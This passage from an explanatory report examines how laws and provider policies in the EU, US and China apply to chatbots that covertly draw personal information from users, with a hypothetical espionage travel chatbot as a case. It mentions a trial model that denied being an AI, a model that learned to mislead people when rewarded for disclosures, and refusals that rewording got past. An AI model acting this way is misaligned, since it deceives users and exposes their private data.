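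Gressel and colleagues also suggest that people could test a suspicious contact with a task that humans do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Such tasks stop working as models improve, and human scammers who use a model to write messages could solve the puzzle themselves. The tasks also don't help against a chatbot that admits it is one.

Deciding in advance what to keep secret requires no software and works against any model. Specific instructions about what to keep secret roughly halved disclosure in the ViKing phone experiment. They protect facts that people know they are giving away, such as a password, better than facts that someone can infer from a passing remark.

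## Laws and provider rules

Few laws mention drawing information out of people. A US law bans the use of pretexts to obtain bank records, and a new Chinese rule covers chatbots that offer emotional companionship. Most other rules apply to covert elicitation only indirectly, by requiring organisations to explain why they collect data or by forbidding deception.

### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is probably the strongest general rule against covert elicitation. It applies whether a person or a machine asks the questions. *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), lists the main requirements. An organisation must handle personal data fairly and openly, collect it for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and limit it to what those purposes require. The European Commission's *Principles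 of personal data processing under the GDPR* adds that the organisation must tell people the purpose when it collects their data.

A chatbot with a hidden task breaks these rules almost by definition. The invented assistant that planned a trip to Lisbon could lawfully have asked for the user's departure airport, but not recorded her home city for some other purpose, even though she had mentioned the tram herself. The recorded city was only a guess, but the EU's highest court has held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. The law would apply if the operator could identify her, for instance from the email address on her account.

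The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services, including free ones, to people inside it. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data. The case shows that a European regulator will pursue a foreign chatbot company, though it didn't involve a chatbot with a hidden task.

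EU governments want to simplify the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced their agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come. The existing rules therefore still apply.

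### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
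- The behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that invents a reason for its questions would probably meet the first three, since many people would not answer if they knew the real reason. Harm is harder to show because the main types in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and do not include loss of privacy. A chatbot that collects bank details for a fraud would probably qualify, while one that only records job titles might not.

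The Commission's closest example to elicitation is a game that reads brain signals and secretly trains players' brains to reveal things like bank information. Even this is illegal only if it can cause significant harm. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected counts towards significance, but the effect on each person must still be significant. A chatbot that slightly harmed millions of users might therefore not be banned.

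Article 5 can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. For example, the ban could cover a model that learned to mislead people because its developer rewarded it for the number of disclosures it obtained. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission recommends reading the ban narrowly partly because the fines are so large. A narrow reading leaves a gap, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the GDPR already regulates manipulation that relies on personal data.

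Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) state that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and that the notice must come no later than the first interaction. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. The model in the week-long WhatsApp trial denied being an AI, and a commercial version that did the same would break this rule.

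However, the chatbot doesn't have to reveal what it is trying to find out. People in the London and Beijing trials knew they were talking to a chatbot and still disclosed personal information. Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot could even help a malicious operator, because people in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues worried less about being judged when they believed no human was listening. The European Commission states that a system that complies with Article 50 may still be illegal for other reasons.

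Under the guidelines, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as handling correspondence or negotiating) should disclose that they are artificial and also on whose behalf they are acting. An AI recruiter that complied would have to name its client, which would undermine the approach that fake consultancies use, but a dishonest one would give a false name. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation of an article that mentions just the disclosure that a system is artificial.

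Article 50 also doesn't cover a person who uses AI to help write messages, then reviews and sends them. Most of the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT roughly this way. Ordinary fraud law already applies to them.

### American law on pretexts and deception

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 makes it illegal to obtain a financial institution's customer information through false statements. It covers lies told to the customer as well as to the bank, so it could apply to a chatbot that invented a reason for needing someone's account balance. Serious violators can go to prison. In 2001 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the law against three information brokers who had obtained people's bank details under false pretences.

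The ban applies only to false statements, so a chatbot that doesn't disclose its purpose might avoid it. It also covers only information that a bank holds through its relationship with a customer, not facts such as someone's employer or health. A later law gives similar protection to phone records, but Congress has never passed a general ban on pretexts.

The FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices is much broader. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone lost money.

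The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company, comes close to covert elicitation. BetterHelp asked new users about their mental health and promised to keep the answers private. According to the FTC, it then shared users' data with companies such as Facebook for advertising. In 2023, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. The questions made sense for a therapy service, and the deception was in how BetterHelp used the answers. A travel chatbot that secretly passed on users' answers would raise the same issue.

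Since 2024 an FTC rule has also banned posing as a business or government agency. It would cover the scammers who used ChatGPT while pretending to be the FBI's complaint centre, but the FTC would have to find them to enforce it. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that several American states require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. These laws have the same weakness as Article 50, because a chatbot's operator can still hide the purpose of its questions.

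### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like AI services come closest to naming elicitation explicitly. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates Article 8 as forbidding providers to generate content that "induces or extracts" personal information, private matters, or state, work or trade secrets. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), instead uses words for drawing information out or obtaining it by fraud.

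The draft already contained the ban, which Mayer Brown (2026) summarises as covering "classified or sensitive information". The final text also covers ordinary personal information, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms.

Read literally, the rule would forbid a companion chatbot from asking a user's name. That can't be the intention, because Article 12 requires providers to collect users' ages and emergency contacts. Regulators will presumably have to distinguish normal questions from improper ones, but the text has no criteria for doing so. An obvious test would be whether a question has a hidden purpose, which Article 8 doesn't mention.

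The rules apply only to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, question-answering and work assistants that don't provide such interaction. A chatbot like the reciprocal one in London might qualify if people kept returning to it for sympathy, but a brisk travel assistant would not. Latham & Watkins also think the rules probably don't extend to providers outside China. The rules don't protect people abroad from an operator inside China either, because they cover only services offered to the public in China.

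Under Article 16, a provider needs the user's consent to give conversation data to anyone else, and separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information. Other laws can make exceptions to both requirements, and these could include laws that require companies to help the state.

Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover topics such as training data, users in crisis and the protection of children, but it need not cover whether the chatbot draws out personal information. Where no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford these fines, but the authorities can also order it to shut the service down.

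### What AI companies and chatbot stores forbid

AI companies set their own rules for customers. The versions compared here date from 2024 and 2025, and companies revise them often.

| Policy | Personal information | Deception | Intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No profiling people or compiling their private information without authorisation | No deceit, scams or impersonation | Only with OpenAI's approval |
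| Anthropic, September 2025 | No collecting or soliciting private information without permission | No passing the model off as a human | Exceptions for some government customers |
| Google, December 2024 | No using personal data without legally required consent | No scams or other deceptive actions | Not named |
| Meta (for Llama 4), April 2025 | No collecting or inferring private information without a legal right to it | No passing output off as human | Bans espionage |

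Anthropic's policy comes closest to describing elicitation because it forbids both soliciting and collecting private information without permission. But an operator could argue that anyone who answers a question has given permission. The policy would be clearer if it required permission from someone who knew what the information was for. Google's and Meta's rules on personal information depend on local law, so they add little in countries with weak privacy laws.

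A company can enforce its usage policy much faster than a court can enforce a law. OpenAI banned the accounts behind the fake consultancies without proving who ran them. Meta has no account to close when someone downloads Llama, and can only take legal action against a user it can identify. Mistral 7B, which the London trial used alongside Llama, came with a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use the model.

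Stores for custom chatbots can check what builders publish. OpenAI's January 2024 rules barred builders from asking users for payment card details, government identity numbers or passwords. This ban is easy to enforce because software can search for such requests. The list doesn't include employers or job duties, which only the general rule on personal data would cover.

A chatbot store's design may protect people better than its rules. When OpenAI introduced custom chatbots in November 2023, it said that builders could not see users' conversations and that users would decide whether a chatbot could send data to an outside service. A builder whose chatbot secretly collects personal information therefore has to get the answers sent outside the store. Users may still approve the transfer if it seems to be part of booking a flight, but the store's operator can see where the data is going.

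Legal duties on app stores vary. China's Article 25 requires them to check that human-like services have completed safety assessments, and to refuse or remove services that break the rules. The EU's Article 50 mainly binds chatbot providers. The European Commission only encourages platforms that merely pass on other people's AI-generated content to take similar care, although other EU laws may impose duties on them.

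### A travel chatbot working for a foreign service

Suppose a company registered outside Europe offers a free travel chatbot. The chatbot says it is an AI and gives good advice about trains and hotels. It also asks users what they do for a living, supposedly to suggest professional events. A woman in Toulouse replies that she tests satellite antennas and can't travel during the month before a launch. The chatbot finds her a cheap week in April. Its hidden notes about her employer and duties go to a foreign intelligence service.

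The GDPR clearly forbids this, because the company gave a false purpose, collected details it didn't need for the trip and concealed who would receive them. A regulator would only need to show that the company used the answers for an undisclosed purpose, not that the recipient was an intelligence service.

The AI Act is less useful. The chatbot complies with Article 50 because it says it is an AI. Article 5 requires significant harm, and the woman in Toulouse has so far lost nothing she would notice. Authorities could argue that the service was likely to use the notes to pressure her later. They could also argue that her employer would suffer, since the article counts harm to others. But they would need evidence of what the service planned to do.

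In the United States, the ban on using pretexts to get financial information would not apply because the chatbot didn't ask for bank information. The FTC could treat the false reason the chatbot gave for its question as deceptive, but an order against the company might be hard to enforce if it had no staff or money in the country.

Espionage law fits the conduct better but is hard to apply to people abroad. It is a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. In 2020 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who had worked for Chinese intelligence, pleaded guilty to this offence. He had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy, received more than 400 CVs and paid Americans to write reports. American authorities could arrest him because he travelled to the United States, but the travel chatbot's operators can do similar work without leaving home.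 Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service with activities relating to the UK, but when the conduct takes place entirely abroad, the offence mostly covers British people and organisations.

China's rules would not apply even to Chinese users, because the chatbot doesn't offer continuing emotional interaction. If the AI company whose model powers the chatbot noticed the misuse, it could close the operators' account under any of the four policies. The operators could then switch to a downloaded model.

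The result would be different if an EU country's own intelligence service ran the chatbot. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, even when a private contractor runs them, and the GDPR leaves national security to member states. The service's powers would depend on the country's intelligence law.

The AI Act's national security exclusion doesn't specify whose national security counts, so a foreign intelligence service might try to rely on it too. But the European Commission says that systems with both security and civilian purposes fall under the Act, which could include a chatbot that also gives the public real travel advice. The service could argue that the travel advice was only a cover, but a regulator is unlikely ever to hear that argument because the service would have to admit to running the chatbot.

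Identifying the operator matters more for punishment than for proving a violation. OpenAI linked one fake consultancy to China through its users' working hours and writing. That evidence is enough to justify closing accounts but would be weak in a criminal trial. If investigators can identify only the company that registered the chatbot, they can block the service and warn its users, but the intelligence agency behind it keeps the information it collected and can start again under another name.

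### Restricting the capability or its deceptive use

Laws against deception work best on organisations with something to lose, such as BetterHelp, but intelligence services and scam gangs mostly ignore them. This is the main argument for restricting the capability itself, for instance by training models to avoid personal questions or by not releasing models that are especially good at asking them. Such restrictions would not require identifying the operator or proving intent.

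However, it would affect everyone who uses the model honestly. A medical chatbot that stopped after one personal question could miss an important symptom, and a careers adviser has to ask about someone's job duties. Patients and clients would get worse help immediately, while the benefit would be small as long as people could still download older models.

European law already protects much of this work. Under Recital 29 of the AI Act, the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows professional standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. The Act also excludes systems developed solely for scientific research, although data protection law still applies to them. The European Commission specifically mentions research into how people respond to deceptive AI. Without such an exclusion, researchers could not easily repeat the London trial with newer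 models.

A restriction on hidden tasks would interfere much less with legitimate uses. A model could ask about a patient's drinking but refuse instructions to conceal why it was asking. This would not hinder an honest clinic, which can explain its questions. Researchers who need to hide a study's purpose could apply for an exception and show that an ethics board had approved the study. Rewording the instructions got past the London models' refusals, so the restriction would stop careless operators more reliably than determined ones.

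Checking where a chatbot sends users' answers would help with operators who word their instructions carefully. A chatbot store could require builders to identify themselves, explain why each kind of personal information leaves the platform, and name who receives it. A clinic would have to provide much of this under the GDPR anyway. None of this would affect a chatbot that runs on the operator's own computers.

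The case for restriction is stronger when a developer has trained a model specifically to get people to reveal what they want to hide. Few honest services need that skill, so withholding the model would disrupt legitimate uses less than weakening every general chatbot would. It would still affect some, such as the legal interviewer that Wang, Lu and colleagues built. A developer could offer such a model to law firms through a monitored service without publishing its weights, but the firms would then have to let an outside company handle conversations that clients expect to stay between them and their lawyer.
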